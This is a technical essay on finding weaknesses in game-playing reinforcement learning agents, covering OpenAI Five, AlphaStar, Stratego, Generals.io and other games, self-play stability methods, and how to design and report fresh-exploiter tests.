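OpenAI Five's developers got much of the variety in training by changing the game itself. Heroes started with random changes to properties such as their level, gold, speed and armour. The system drew each team at random from 17 heroes, which allows 6,188 possible teams. It also randomly added, removed or swapped some of the items in the scripted purchases, so that the agent would meet opponents with unusual equipment.

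Randomization can make a skill easier to discover, a purpose for which AlphaStar used human games. Early in OpenAI Five's training, Roshan, a powerful monster that stays in one place on the map, killed the heroes whenever they approached it. By the time they were strong enough to win, they would have learned never to go near it. OpenAI therefore set Roshan's health randomly between zero and its full value, so that even a weak team could sometimes kill it and learn that this was useful.

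The agents tended to keep all five heroes together in one lane and fight anyone who came, which brought quick gains but gave up the resources in the other lanes. To break this habit, the team also began assigning heroes to lanes at random and penalising them for leaving. Berner and colleagues later compared training with and without this change and found little benefit. If they judged the two runs by skill rating, as in their other comparisons, the test may have missed an effect on robustness, because most of the opponents used for the rating came from OpenAI Five's own training history.

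The evidence for randomization as a whole is better, though informal. In March 2017, an early agent for one-on-one Dota could beat scripted bots but was confused by human opponents. According to OpenAI, it began to beat people after the team randomized the units' properties. Later, one test player kept beating it but started to lose after the team increased the randomization.

Random variation is an easy way to repair a weakness, since nobody has to identify the weakness first. But it covers only the features that developers decide to vary, and it doesn't target the agent's mistakes. In OpenAI's project, people worked out how to use unusual situations against the agent, whereas random variation gives no opponent a reason to do so.

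### People in the role of exploiters

The one-on-one agent played several professionals in August 2017, during the week of the game's world championship. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes how one of them, Pajkatt, won a game by buying a magic wand unusually early. He baited the agent into a fight it predicted it would win, then used the wand and other items to heal. The agent usually predicted the winner of a fight very well, but it had never faced an opponent with an early wand.

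Self-play could not have found this weakness because the agents could buy only item combinations from a list written by the team, and the early wand was not on it. An exploiter limited to the same list would also have missed the weakness. The team fixed the weakness by adding the purchase to the list and continuing to train.

Self-play did find and repair another weakness in the same week. The agent suddenly began to lose a lot of health at the start of each game, and the team considered going back to an older version. The agent turned out to be luring copies of itself into attacking too aggressively, and with more self-play it learned to counter this.

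By Thursday, the top one-on-one player, Sumail, had lost to the agent 6–0 and called it unbeatable. At a public event, players then took it on in more than 1,000 games, trying to win by any means they could. Three kinds of attack worked:

- Players repeatedly drew the creeps away as they appeared and led dozens of them around the map, until the agent's tower eventually fell.
- Players bought two items that gave them a large advantage in speed, killed the agent early, and used the lead to kill it again.
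- Very skilled players killed it at the start of the game by landing three to five difficult spells in a short time.

Only the third depended mainly on skill. Sumail's six games tested whether a very strong player could win a normal game. The crowd at the event acted like a group of exploiters, because they had many attempts and didn't need a strategy that would work against any other opponent.

The team repeated this kind of test on a larger scale with OpenAI Five. From 18 to 21 April 2019, anyone could play against it online in an event called the Arena. Berner and colleagues wanted to know whether creative or unfamiliar play could beat it consistently. OpenAI Five won 99.4% of its 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. Twenty-nine teams beat it, winning 42 games in total.

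The 99.4% win rate includes 3,140 games that the human team abandoned, which counted as wins for OpenAI Five. People often give up when they are losing, so most of these were probably real wins, but some teams quit before the main game had begun. Of the 4,117 games played to the end, OpenAI Five lost about 1%.

Even this figure doesn't show the most important result, which is that one team won ten games in a row, according to the esports news site ONE Esports. That team accounted for at least ten of the 42 human wins. Such a streak would have been practically impossible if every team had had a 1% chance in each game, so this team had almost certainly found a weakness it could exploit repeatedly.

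The team reportedly relied on split-pushing, attacking in separate lanes and avoiding large fights. It killed OpenAI Five's creeps before they reached the team's base, because buildings take much less damage when no enemy creeps are nearby. The team's heroes used invisibility to escape ambushes and attack buildings, and bought items that do extra damage to buildings. Once OpenAI Five's Ancient was exposed, the team destroyed it before OpenAI Five returned to defend it.

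OpenAI Five trained only against copies of itself and favored large group fights, so it would have had little practice against a team that refused to fight. A main exploiter might have found that strategy, since it earns reward for any kind of win, but it would have had to learn several parts of the strategy before any of them helped it win.

ONE Esports quotes OpenAI's Greg Brockman as saying that OpenAI Five's scripted parts were a clear weakness that more training would not change, but that the agent could still learn to deal with invisibility. A search for weaknesses should therefore list an agent's fixed parts separately, because an exploiter may find a fault there that the main agent cannot correct.

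After the Arena, OpenAI also trained a new agent called Rerun from scratch, using the final version of the code and about a fifth of the original computing power. Rerun won over 98% of its games against OpenAI Five. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, OpenAI Five's exploitability was therefore at least $0.98 - 0.02 = 0.96$, out of a maximum of 1. Rerun was a better player trained by self-play, rather than an exploiter. In a game this complex, an agent can beat the world champions and still have an exploitability close to the maximum, so exploitability alone isn't enough to tell whether the agent has a specific flaw or is just weaker than the best possible player.

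### Making self-play more stable

Straka, Lisý and Schmid divide this kind of training into two loops in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The inner loop improves one agent by reinforcement learning, and the outer loop decides which opponents it faces. PSRO and AlphaStar's league have elaborate outer loops. In plain self-play, the outer loop does almost nothing, because the agent only plays against its current self. Several recent results suggest that a good inner loop can make an elaborate outer loop unnecessary.

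The main improvement is a way to stop the agent from going round in circles. Rudolph and colleagues explain it using a learning rule called magnetic mirror descent, which chooses the next policy by

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_{\pi} \Big[ \sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho) \;-\; \frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t) \Big].$$

$Q(a)$ is the average score of action $a$ against the current policy, so the first term rewards winning. The second term pulls the agent towards a fixed policy $\rho$, often one that plays at random, with strength $\alpha$. The third term keeps the new policy close to the old one, and a larger step size $\tau$ allows bigger changes.

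In rock-paper-scissors, one can calculate from this formula what happens to a policy that is already close to one third for each move:

| pull $\alpha$ | step size $\tau$ | distance from equilibrium after each update |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | grows by 4% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | shrinks by 5% |
| 0.2 | 2 | grows by 9% |

Without the pull, the policy spirals away from equilibrium even when it changes slowly. The pull makes it spiral inwards, but only if the step size stays below about 1.4 at $\alpha = 0.2$, or about 0.12 at $\alpha = 0.02$.

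Playing at random is the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors but not of most games, so a constant pull toward random play would usually keep the agent away from the best policy. Training should therefore start with a strong pull and large steps, then reduce both together. If this works, the last network is itself hard to exploit, whereas fictitious play and PSRO guarantee this only for a mixture of many policies.

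The default settings in standard software often make the pull too weak. In ordinary policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probability of each action directly, the equivalent setting is a bonus for random play. Rudolph and colleagues got the lowest exploitability on average with a bonus between 0.05 and 0.2, but the defaults in seven popular libraries range from 0 to 0.01. Someone who compared a league with self-play at these defaults could easily conclude that self-play fails in such games.

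PSRO did very badly in the same experiments. For four of the five games, Rudolph and colleagues reported exploitability across 50 random settings of PSRO. The median was between 0.99 and 1, and even the 10th percentile was between 0.72 and 0.80 (lower is better). Training each response for longer made the results worse, perhaps because it left time for fewer responses.

However, the experiments changed both loops at once. PSRO trained its responses with DQN, which estimates the value of each action and usually picks the one with the highest value, while the successful self-play agents used policy-gradient methods. The comparison therefore doesn't show how PSRO would have done with policy-gradient methods.

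Good self-play agents can still be exploitable. In a check of their software, Rudolph and colleagues trained agents by magnetic mirror descent and measured an approximate exploitability of about 0.14 in one game and 0.20 in another. An exploitability of 0.20 is equivalent to an opponent beating the agent in 60% of games when none are drawn.

### Stratego and Generals.io

These methods also work in much larger games. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025), Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues used them to train Ataraxos, an agent for the board game Stratego. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag, and a piece's rank stays hidden until it fights. Ataraxos trained only by self-play, and the pull and the step size shrank over time. When choosing a move, it guesses the hidden ranks and plays out possible continuations.

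Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most successful Stratego player in history, and won 15, drew four and lost one. Niemeijer had a real chance to act as an exploiter because he knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, had three weeks in which to prepare between games, and earned more for each win or draw. OpenAI Five's opponents in the Arena had only four days, and AlphaStar's opponents on Battle.net did not know when they were playing it.

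Niemeijer had even more practice against a second agent, which played a faster version of Stratego with eight pieces a side. He first played 50 games against its network without the look-ahead, winning 21, losing 26 and drawing three. He then played 50 against the full agent, which arranged its pieces by the same method and had a similar style. He did worse, with 14 wins, 31 losses and five draws. The look-ahead made the agent stronger, so he may still have learned something useful from the first 50 games, but he hadn't found a trick that reliably beat it.

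Self-play sometimes produced exploitable agents during development. When Sokota and colleagues reduced the pull too quickly, the agent improved fast at first, then became predictable, stopped learning and was often easy to exploit. Early in such a run, anyone watching the skill rating rise would have thought training was going well.

Straka, Lisý and Schmid trained an agent for Generals.io, an online strategy game in which two players expand across a grid, build armies and try to capture each other's base, seeing only the cells next to their own. The agent practised only against its current version and earned reward only for winning or losing. At first it almost never captured a base, so the team started the two bases close together and moved them apart as the agent improved. Like randomizing Roshan's health, this made a rare success common enough for the agent to learn from.

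The team kept a running average of the network's parameters over roughly the last 1,000 of 38,000 training iterations and used it for the real games. From iteration 4,000 onwards, the averaged network beat the latest one by an average of 65 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 59% of games. Straka and colleagues suggest that the average retains some responses to opponents that the latest network no longer meets. Fictitious play has a similar aim, but it averages policies over the whole of training, and its guarantees don't extend to averaging parameters over such a short period.

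In two months on the public ladder, the agent won 946 of 1,147 rated games, or 82.5%, and was first in all ten weekly rankings. Against opponents rated 100 or higher, it won 70%. The two highest-rated people played it often enough to look for weaknesses. One won 67 games and lost 189, and the other won 18 and lost 32. These totals include 15 games played after the two months, of which the same frozen agent won 12. The two players had evidently not found a reliable way to beat it, although no one arranged these games to search for exploits.

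### Strength and exploitability

The successes without exploiters rest on different kinds of evidence:

| | opponents in training | evidence | computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five (Berner and colleagues) | 80% current version, 20% past versions | matches with people | 770 petaflop/s-days |
| benchmark games (Rudolph and colleagues) | current version | exact exploitability | 10 million steps per run |
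| Ataraxos (Sokota and colleagues) | current version | matches with people and programs | about 3,070 hours on H100 chips |
| Generals.io (Straka and colleagues) | current version | matches with people and programs | 672 hours on H200 chips |

(A petaflop/s-day is the work done in a day by a computer that performs $10^{15}$ operations a second.)

Only the benchmark study measured exploitability, in games small enough for a computer to calculate the best response, while the others measured strength. Niemeijer's games come closest to a search for the best response, but he played only 20 of them in full Stratego. The one-on-one Dota agent won its first series against nearly every professional it met before the crowd at the public event found three ways to beat it.

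Whether these results would carry over to StarCraft depends on how hard its counter-strategies are to discover. Some of them, such as attacking with aircraft, lose more games than they win until an agent has mastered every step. Games of Stratego are long too, averaging almost 1,300 moves in training, but both sides have all their pieces from the start, so an agent can try an unusual plan at any moment. Generals.io players have to make some long-term investments, such as spending an army to capture a castle that produces more units, but the game has only one kind of unit, rather than dozens that each take practice.

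Plain self-play can therefore explore these games more easily, and success in them is weak evidence about strategies that only pay off after long practice. In AlphaStar's experiments, reinforcement learning without human data produced an agent far weaker than StarCraft II's built-in bot. Those experiments predate the better-tuned methods, so they don't settle the matter either.

Dota is the closest of these games to StarCraft, and the evidence from it favours a separate search for weaknesses. OpenAI Five trained against past versions of itself, with heavy randomization and an enormous amount of practice, yet a team of people found a strategy that beat it ten times in a row. Exploiters didn't prevent such failures in AlphaStar, though, since strong human players could beat AlphaStar with a cannon rush. The exploiters did make the main agents stronger, but there was no comparison at equal computing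 power.

### Whether a league is worth its cost

The recent agents were cheap to train. Sokota and colleagues put the cost of Ataraxos at less than $8,000. AlphaStar's twelve agents each trained on 32 TPU chips for 44 days. That comes to about 405,000 chip-hours, and exploiters used about 304,000 of them. These numbers don't show how much a league adds to the cost of training, because the chips and games were different. StarCraft is also much slower to simulate than Generals.io, where a single chip can run 40 million turns a second.

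DeepMind's earlier Stratego agent, DeepNash, cost an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million to train, about 500 times as much as Ataraxos, and was weaker. Both agents learned by self-play without exploiters, with a pull towards another policy, though DeepNash's training replaced that policy from time to time. The savings therefore came from better training methods and a faster simulator, not from leaving out exploiters. A league could use most of the same improvements. If each exploiter costs a few thousand dollars to train, adding several is a much easier decision than it was for AlphaStar.

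Removing exploiters also speeds up the main agents' learning by less than the exploiters' share of computing power suggests. Without exploiters, AlphaStar's main agents could have had four times as much computing power, but they wouldn't have learned four times as fast. When Berner and colleagues increased the data in each training step eightfold, early training sped up by a factor of only about 2.5. They expected a greater benefit later in training but didn't measure it.

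Settling the dispute would require training a league and a well-tuned self-play agent in the same game with the same total computing power, then training fresh exploiters against both finished agents. None of the studies here did this. Until then, well-tuned self-play is a sensible starting point, since a league's main agents need a good inner training loop anyway. Exploiters are most likely to be worth adding if winning strategies take long practice to learn, or if opponents can play the finished agent many times and share what they find.

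## Testing whether the league has missed a weakness

When a league's exploiters stop winning, either the main agent has become hard to exploit or the exploiters have become worse at finding its weaknesses. Win rates inside the league look the same in both cases, so the exploiters' declining win rates in Huang and colleagues' re-run of AlphaStar's league did not prove that the main agent was robust.

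A developer can tell the cases apart by freezing the main agent and searching again in a different way:

| why the exploiters stopped winning | check | what happens if this is the reason |
|---|---|---|
| they ran out of time | more budget | the win rate climbs after the old time limit |
| they never won a game to learn from | a new starting point | an exploiter with other skills at the start begins to win |
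| the main agent can counter only the attacks that this league produces | a fresh exploiter, trained outside the league by a different method | the fresh exploiter wins |
| the main agent is robust | all three | no exploiter wins, although the same exploiters beat a weaker copy |

The weaker copy serves as a control, because an exploiter with a software bug would also lose every game. An exploiter's losses are uninformative until it has beaten some opponent. A good control is a copy saved just before the main agent learned to counter a known attack. If the exploiters can't rediscover that attack, their failure against the finished agent is very weak evidence of robustness.

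### How to run a fresh-exploiter test

A fresh exploiter trains against the finished, frozen agent and has no part in the agent's own training. The test has six steps:

1. Freeze the agent in the form in which people will use it.
2. Choose at least two starting points for the exploiters.
3. Set a training budget, and decide in advance when to extend it.
4. Train several exploiters from each starting point, and for each seat if the seats in the game differ.
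5. Replay the strongest exploiters in new games, and report the best result along with every learning curve.
6. Watch the winning games and group them by strategy.

As during training, a reliable win proves a weakness, while a failure describes only the search.

Training an exploiter against a frozen agent is harder when the agent looks ahead before each move, because it may be too slow for the millions of games the exploiter needs. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) describes this problem with SearchBot, an agent for a version of the seven-player board game Diplomacy in which players can't send messages. The researchers trained a network to imitate SearchBot and then trained an exploiter against the imitation. They expected SearchBot to be less exploitable than the imitation. An attack found this way may depend on a mistake that only the imitation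 makes, so it should be replayed against the real agent. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) made the training loop fast enough to exploit a search agent directly, without an imitation, in a two-player version of the game.

The usual starting points have different drawbacks:

| starting point | advantage | drawback |
|---|---|---|
| random parameters | no inherited habits | may never win, and so never learn |
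| imitation of human play | can already play the game | favours attacks that people use |
| the target's own parameters | starts at the target's level | may share the target's blind spots |

The SearchBot researchers started their exploiters from the target network's parameters and found this critical for stable training. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* compared an exploiter that treated the target as a black box with one that started from the target's own networks. Using both kinds of exploiter is sensible, because one that starts from the target's networks is less likely to find plans the target never considers.

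Different learning algorithms can also miss different attacks. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), a study of games with thousands of agents, trained three kinds of exploiter against each policy and reported the best result. The two weaker kinds reached at least 94% of the strongest one's score, and no exploiter improved by as much as 1% over the last 50 of 200 training iterations. It is therefore less likely that a large weakness was missed because of the choice of algorithm or too little training. The study still reports its result as a lower bound, because all three exploiters could have missed the same attack.

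Testing with a limited exploiter can change which agent looks better. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) tested its agents with a limited "few-shot" exploiter and with the best exploiter the researchers could find for each agent. Two of the trained agents looked less exploitable than one that only imitated people when tested with the few-shot exploiter, but the comparison was less clear with the best exploiters.

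Learning curves show whether an exploiter was still improving when it reached its training limit. They also help compare agents that all eventually lose, because, as Timbers and colleagues point out, the amount of training an exploiter needs is itself a measure of an agent's strength. If exploiters beat one agent after a million steps and another after a hundred million, the second is harder to exploit in practice, even if both end up losing every game.

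An exploiter's best result needs to be replayed because the highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate the true win rate. Suppose the exploiter wins exactly half its games throughout training, and the developer evaluates it 200 times over 100 games each. Each evaluation has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so the highest of the 200 scores will be about 64% on average, by chance alone. If the developer saved the copy that scored highest and played another 1,000 games with it, it would win about 50% of them.

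It's also worth playing a successful exploiter against the rest of the league. If it loses to most other players, it has found a specific flaw in its target, but if it beats them too, it may just be a stronger player.

### A worked example

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) tested an agent called Solly in much this way. Solly learned the bluffing game Liar's Poker by self-play. Each player holds a few hidden digits and bids on how often a digit appears across all hands. When nobody raises a bid, the bidder wins 1 unit from each opponent if the bid is correct and pays each of them 1 unit if it is wrong.

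In the three-player game, Dewey and colleagues trained a separate exploiter for each seat against two frozen copies of Solly. They trained each exploiter for a million steps, tested it over 1,000 rounds every 5,000 steps, and reported the average of the last ten tests rather than the highest result. They repeated this for copies of Solly saved at different points in training.

The exploiters won about 1.0 unit a round against a copy saved after 10,000 steps, but only about 0.25 against the more advanced copies. The early copy acts as a control, because it shows that the exploiters could find a large weakness when there was one. An exploiter that played like Solly would average 0 over the three seats, so 0.25 is still a gain.

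Dewey and colleagues also tried an exploiter with layers four times as large and a bigger training batch, but it did no better. Network size therefore probably did not limit the exploiters. However, they all used the same learning algorithm, so the test provides less evidence about attacks that are hard to learn with that algorithm.

In the two-player game, an exploiter won 56% of 1,000 hands. Elite human players won 52% of 100 hands, but 100 hands are too few to distinguish 52% from an even result. Players with decades of experience can still miss a weakness in a short match.

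### What a failed search can rule out

Suppose each search has a probability $p$ of finding a particular weakness. The chance that $n$ independent searches all miss it is

$$(1-p)^n .$$

If $p$, the chance that one search finds the weakness, is 50%, five searches will all miss it only 3% of the time. If $p$ is 10%, they will all miss it 59% of the time, and the developer would need 29 searches to bring that below 5%. Researchers often train only three to five exploiters, which is enough to find easy weaknesses but not harder ones.

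A developer can estimate $p$ for a known weakness by running the test on a copy saved before the repair and counting how many searches rediscover it. Unknown weaknesses are probably harder to find, since the league has already missed them. For some attacks, $p$ may be practically zero from a given starting point. For example, an exploiter that can't fly aircraft at the start may almost never find an attack that uses them. Repeating the same search won't help in that case, but a different starting point might.

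Grouping the wins by strategy gives a rough idea of how much is left to find. Suppose ten exploiters beat the agent: six with aircraft, two with a worker rush, one with a cannon rush and one from a hidden base. Two of the strategies appear only once in the ten wins, so the Good–Turing estimate, a standard method for estimating what a survey has missed, puts the chance that the next successful exploiter will use a new strategy at 2/10, or 20%. If all ten had used aircraft, the estimate would be 0. The estimate applies only to further searches of the same kind, so ten exploiters with the same starting point could all use the same strategy and still miss most of the agent's weaknesses.

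Deciding what counts as the same strategy takes some judgement. One test is to train a copy of the agent against one exploiter and see which of the others stop winning. If an aircraft attack from a hidden base fails once the agent can handle aircraft from the main base, the two attacks probably used the same weakness.

### Street Fighter agents

The fresh-exploiter test in *FightLadder*, in which the league-trained agent lost 94% of its games, also shows that a league's own results may reveal little. The researchers took the highest-rated Street Fighter agent from each of several training methods. Against each agent, they trained three new exploiters in separate runs, continuing each run until the exploiter stopped improving. All the two-player methods started from the same policy, which had learned only to beat the game's built-in opponent. The table lists results separately for agents that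 played on the left and right of the screen.

| training method | million steps (left / right) | Elo (left / right) | new exploiter's win rate (left / right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| built-in opponent only | not reported | not reported | 99% / 99% |
| two agents learning together | 46 / 46 | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
| the same, with one learning more slowly | 51 / 46 | 1080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| fictitious self-play | 262 / 244 | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
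| PSRO | 176 / 161 | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
| league | 647 / 630 | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |

An unexploitable agent would have held the exploiter to about 50%. None came close.

On the left side, the league's agent was rated 600 points above the agent from a simpler method, in which two agents learn together. Under the rating formula, that lead corresponds to winning about 97% of games. Yet the new exploiter's win rate was only two percentage points lower against the league's agent, which is less than the variation between repeated runs. On the right side, the league's agent was slightly more exploitable than the simpler method's agent, after about 14 times as many training steps.

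The league's internal results looked much better. At one point in training, the left-side main agent beat every right-side player in the league except the right-side main agent. The right-side main exploiter could beat every past copy of the left-side main agent, but not the current one. A developer who saw only these results might have concluded that the main agent no longer had weaknesses its exploiters could use.

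None of these agents was especially strong. On the right side, the built-in opponent was rated 1541, higher than any trained agent, so some of the exploiters may have won through better general play. A longer or larger league might have done better.

### Pokémon agents

In *VGC-Bench*, Angliss, Cui and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of test on agents for competitive Pokémon battles. Each player brings a team of six creatures, chooses four for the battle, and fights with two at a time. Both players choose their moves simultaneously. There are about $10^{139}$ possible teams, and a strategy that works for one may be useless for another.

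The researchers trained agents with 1, 3, 10 or 30 different teams and tested the highest-rated agent from each group. The exploiters started from a policy that imitated human players. After 3 million training steps, the exploiters won about 100% of games against all four agents.

These agents learned to imitate people and then improved by self-play, fictitious play or double oracle. Unlike AlphaStar's league, their training had no separate exploiters to search for weaknesses. The result therefore shows how exploitable agents from these simpler methods can be, but not whether a league would have fixed the problem.

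The one-team agent had also won games against a player who had qualified for the Pokémon world championships. It won all five games against an intermediate player and two of five against an advanced one. Strong players reported that they could adapt to it and beat it after enough games in a row, which fits the exploiter's result.

Angliss and colleagues define exploitability as the exploiter's win rate in its best team match-up. This makes the test more severe for agents trained with several teams, because an agent that plays 29 teams well and one badly could still have an exploitability of 100%. One team in a match-up may also have a natural advantage over the other. The one-team agent gives the clearest evidence, because both players use the same team.

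The scores of about 100% for all four agents in the 2025 version of the benchmark also do not show which agent is the most exploitable. The number of steps each exploiter needed would have been more informative. In a revised version, Angliss, Cui and colleagues (2026) report that agents trained with more teams are more exploitable, though they do better with teams they have never seen.

### A resource-sharing game

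A fresh exploiter can also miss a weakness that a very simple script reveals. *Learning to Contest* (Savcı, 2026) studies a game in which six agents share one unit of a resource at each of 100 steps. Each agent either claims the unit or yields. A single claimant gets all of it. If several agents claim it, a fraction $c$ is wasted and they split the rest equally. If nobody claims it, the agent with the least so far receives it.

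Cooperative agents can share fairly by yielding, but a selfish agent, or defector, can then claim everything. Cooperators can resist by claiming too, but this wastes part of the resource. Savcı measures the damage as the defector's share of everything the agents receive, divided by a fair share of one sixth. The ratio is 1 when the defector gets a fair share and 6 when it takes everything. Like exploitability, it rises when an agent can take advantage of the others, though it is not exploitability in the usual sense.

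The league alternated between training a new defector against the current cooperators and training the cooperators against all past defectors. After six rounds, Savcı froze the cooperators and trained a fresh defector against them for 1,500 updates. For comparison, other cooperators trained only against a fixed defector that always claimed.

| waste $c$ | trained with a fixed defector: fresh defector | trained in the league: fresh defector | trained in the league: script that always claims |
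|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.90 | 1.33 | 1.28 |
| 0.5 | 2.03 | 1.36 | 1.72 |
| 0.7 | 2.06 | 1.51 | 2.29 |
| 0.9 | 2.24 | 1.20 | 3.93 |

(The results for the script come from a repeat of the league training, in which fresh defectors scored about the same as before.)

League training reduced the fresh defector's result from 1.90–2.24 to 1.20–1.51. At $c = 0.9$, the league-trained cooperators looked almost perfectly fair. But a script that always claimed took about 65% of what the agents received, compared with 20% for the trained defector.

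Savcı's explanation is that the cooperators deter defectors but are not immune to them. The trained defector learned that the cooperators would claim in response, so at two of the waste levels it hardly ever claimed until the last quarter of the game, when little time was left for retaliation. The script did not respond to the retaliation. When $c$ is 0.9, retaliating earns a cooperator only 0.05 units a step, so it has little reason to continue.

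However, the trained defector may not have failed at its own task. It earned reward for the amount it collected, but the table measures its share. A defector that collects 20 units out of 100 scores 1.2, while one that collects only 10 out of 15 scores 4.0. Since fights over the resource destroy most of it at $c = 0.9$, the script may have had a larger share of a much smaller total. A fresh-exploiter test should therefore reward the exploiter for the same quantity that the test measures.

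Savcı responded by reporting whichever of the two defectors did more damage. Other tests can easily do the same, since simple scripts take almost no compute to run. In more complex games, agents that each follow a common human strategy, such as AlphaStar's validation agents, serve a similar purpose.

The benefit also did not depend on having a league. At $c = 0.3$ and $c = 0.5$, Savcı compared league training with training against a single learning defector and against a group of four, and the differences in results were within the range of chance. The benefit seems to have come from practising against a defector that could learn.

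### Searching for situations in which the agent errs

A fresh exploiter has to play from the start of the game and reach a position that its target handles badly. A tester can instead place the finished agent directly in unusual situations and look for mistakes. Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) developed a method of this kind, MADRID, in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*. They used it on TiZero, an agent that controls a whole team in a football simulator and had trained for 45 days, partly by self-play.

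A situation consists of the positions of the ball and 20 players (the two goalkeepers always start near their goals). To judge whether TiZero plays a situation badly, MADRID compares it with 51 reference policies: 48 copies of TiZero saved during training and three simple bots that come with the simulator. The measure is an estimate of *regret*, which is how much better another policy would have done:

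$$\text{regret} = V(\text{reference}, \text{TiZero}) - V(\text{TiZero}, \text{TiZero}).$$

Here $V(A,B)$ is the average result for $A$ when it plays against $B$ from that situation, with 1 for scoring, −1 for conceding and 0 for no goal. The opponent is TiZero in both cases. If the reference scores in three of four attempts, TiZero scores in one of four, and the other attempts end without a goal, the regret is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

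MADRID divides the pitch into 160 cells according to where the ball is, and keeps the worst situation it has found for each cell and each reference policy. The search then repeats four steps:

1. Pick a stored situation and its reference policy.
2. Move the players and the ball slightly at random.
3. Play the new situation four times with the reference and four times with TiZero, for up to 128 steps each time. (A full game has 3,000.)
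4. Store the new situation if its cell is empty or if its regret is higher than that of the one already there.

Keeping a separate record for each cell prevents the search from filling its results with variations of one mistake near one goal. The search also works better when it builds on earlier finds. Samvelyan and colleagues compared MADRID with a version that kept the same records but generated every situation from scratch, and that version fell behind as the search went on.

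When the researchers placed the players at random, the average regret was slightly below zero, so TiZero usually played better than the references. After 5,000 rounds of searching, a reference policy that was weaker overall did better than TiZero in about 90% of the situations MADRID had found. The references scored against TiZero about 70% of the time.

Samvelyan and colleagues list 11 kinds of mistake, including:

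- TiZero passes to players who are clearly offside, which gives the other team a free kick.
- It sometimes shoots into its own goal.
- Its players always sprint, and its defenders try to block opponents rather than tackle them, so a slow attacker can walk past three of them and score.
- It shoots from narrow angles when it could first move to a better position.
- It hesitates in front of the goal until a defender or the goalkeeper takes the ball.

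A win rate combines all the situations that come up in a game, so a high one can hide bad play in rare situations. TiZero could beat every reference policy over full games and still pass to offside players. MADRID also identifies the situation in which the agent makes a mistake and provides an example of better play, which gives the developer a starting point for fixing it. Samvelyan and colleagues did not test whether training TiZero on these situations would fix the mistakes, and left that to later work.

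The method misses any mistake that TiZero shares with all 51 references, because the regret is then zero. Shared mistakes are more likely because 48 of the references are earlier versions of TiZero. Each estimate is also noisy, since it comes from only four attempts, and keeping the highest estimate favours situations where the reference was lucky. A developer should replay the stored situations many more times before relying on their scores.

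Some of the situations MADRID finds may never occur in a real game, since its search can put players anywhere on the pitch. To test whether an opponent could exploit a mistake, a developer can train a new exploiter from the situation MADRID found, then gradually move its starting positions back toward the kick-off. If the exploiter can still force the mistake from a normal start, opponents can exploit it. If not, the mistake may still matter when the situation comes up by accident.

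### What to report about a league

A statement that exploiters rarely beat the main agent is hard to interpret without knowing how they searched. A useful report would include:

- the budget of every exploiter, and whether it stopped because it had won, because its results had levelled off or because its time had run out
- the starting points, learning algorithms and rewards, and the parts of the game that the exploiters could not control
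- the number of distinct weaknesses they found, with a recorded game for each
- the results of testing each repair
- the results against exploiters and scripts that the main agent never met in training

Counting distinct weaknesses rather than winning exploiters avoids mistaking 50 copies of one attack for a thorough search. The report should also include failed searches, because the best result alone doesn't show whether one in two exploiters found the weakness or one in a hundred.

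A main agent that wins a rematch against the exploiter that revealed its weakness may have learned only to counter that exploiter's exact timing, and may still lose to a slightly later attack. The developer should therefore let that exploiter continue training against the repaired agent, and also train new exploiters from the same starting point. The developer should also test the repaired agent against earlier exploiters, in case the repair has brought back an earlier weakness.

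The exploiters for the final test have to stay out of training. Once the main agent has practised against one, beating it no longer shows how the agent would handle an unfamiliar attack, and the developer needs a new exploiter for the next test. Some of the test exploiters should also use a different starting point or learning algorithm from the league's exploiters, since one built the same way will tend to find attacks the main agent already knows.

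## Why strong agents keep exploitable gaps after league training

In December 2018, AlphaStar won all ten of its recorded games against the professionals TLO and MaNa. In January 2019, MaNa beat a new version of the agent in a single live game. The final AlphaStar trained for longer, in a league with exploiters, but still lost ladder games to cannon rushes.

### MaNa's live game

The January version came from a 14-day league that did not yet have the fixed roles of main agent, main exploiter and league exploiter. DeepMind created new agents by copying existing ones, froze the originals, and gave each agent its own objective, such as beating a single competitor, or beating many competitors and building more of a certain unit. For each recorded game, DeepMind drew a different agent from the league's equilibrium mixture, so neither professional could learn one agent's habits over several games.

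MaNa's live opponent was a prototype that had to move a camera around, as people do, while the earlier agents could observe all visible units on the map at once. The prototype had trained against the league for seven days, and DeepMind still rated it well above MaNa in internal estimates.

According to *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*, a report on the esports site TL.net, AlphaStar relied on a large force of Stalkers, and MaNa beat it by scouting carefully and building a stronger army of Immortals. *Rethinking of AlphaStar* (Liu, 2021) points out that MaNa also left an Observer, an invisible scout, in AlphaStar's base. This let him see its army and technology unnoticed. He also raided with a Warp Prism, a flying transport. A commenter on the TL.net page noted that AlphaStar responded to these raids the same way every time, and that MaNa exploited this.

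MaNa, a strong player, found a weakness in the prototype within minutes, but we can't tell from one game how often he could have repeated the win. The league may not have caused the weakness, since the agent was also new to the camera and had trained only briefly.

AlphaStar's earlier wins may have hidden similar weaknesses. Many observers thought it had won because it controlled its units faster and more accurately than any person could. Korzekwa (2019) considers this view mostly correct in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*. An agent with that advantage can win many games with a poor strategy.

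### Cannon rushes on the ladder

DeepMind (2019) trained the final AlphaStar in a 44-day league with main exploiters, league exploiters and resets. It started the league only from imitation policies, without reusing agents from earlier experiments, and published replays of all the ladder games.

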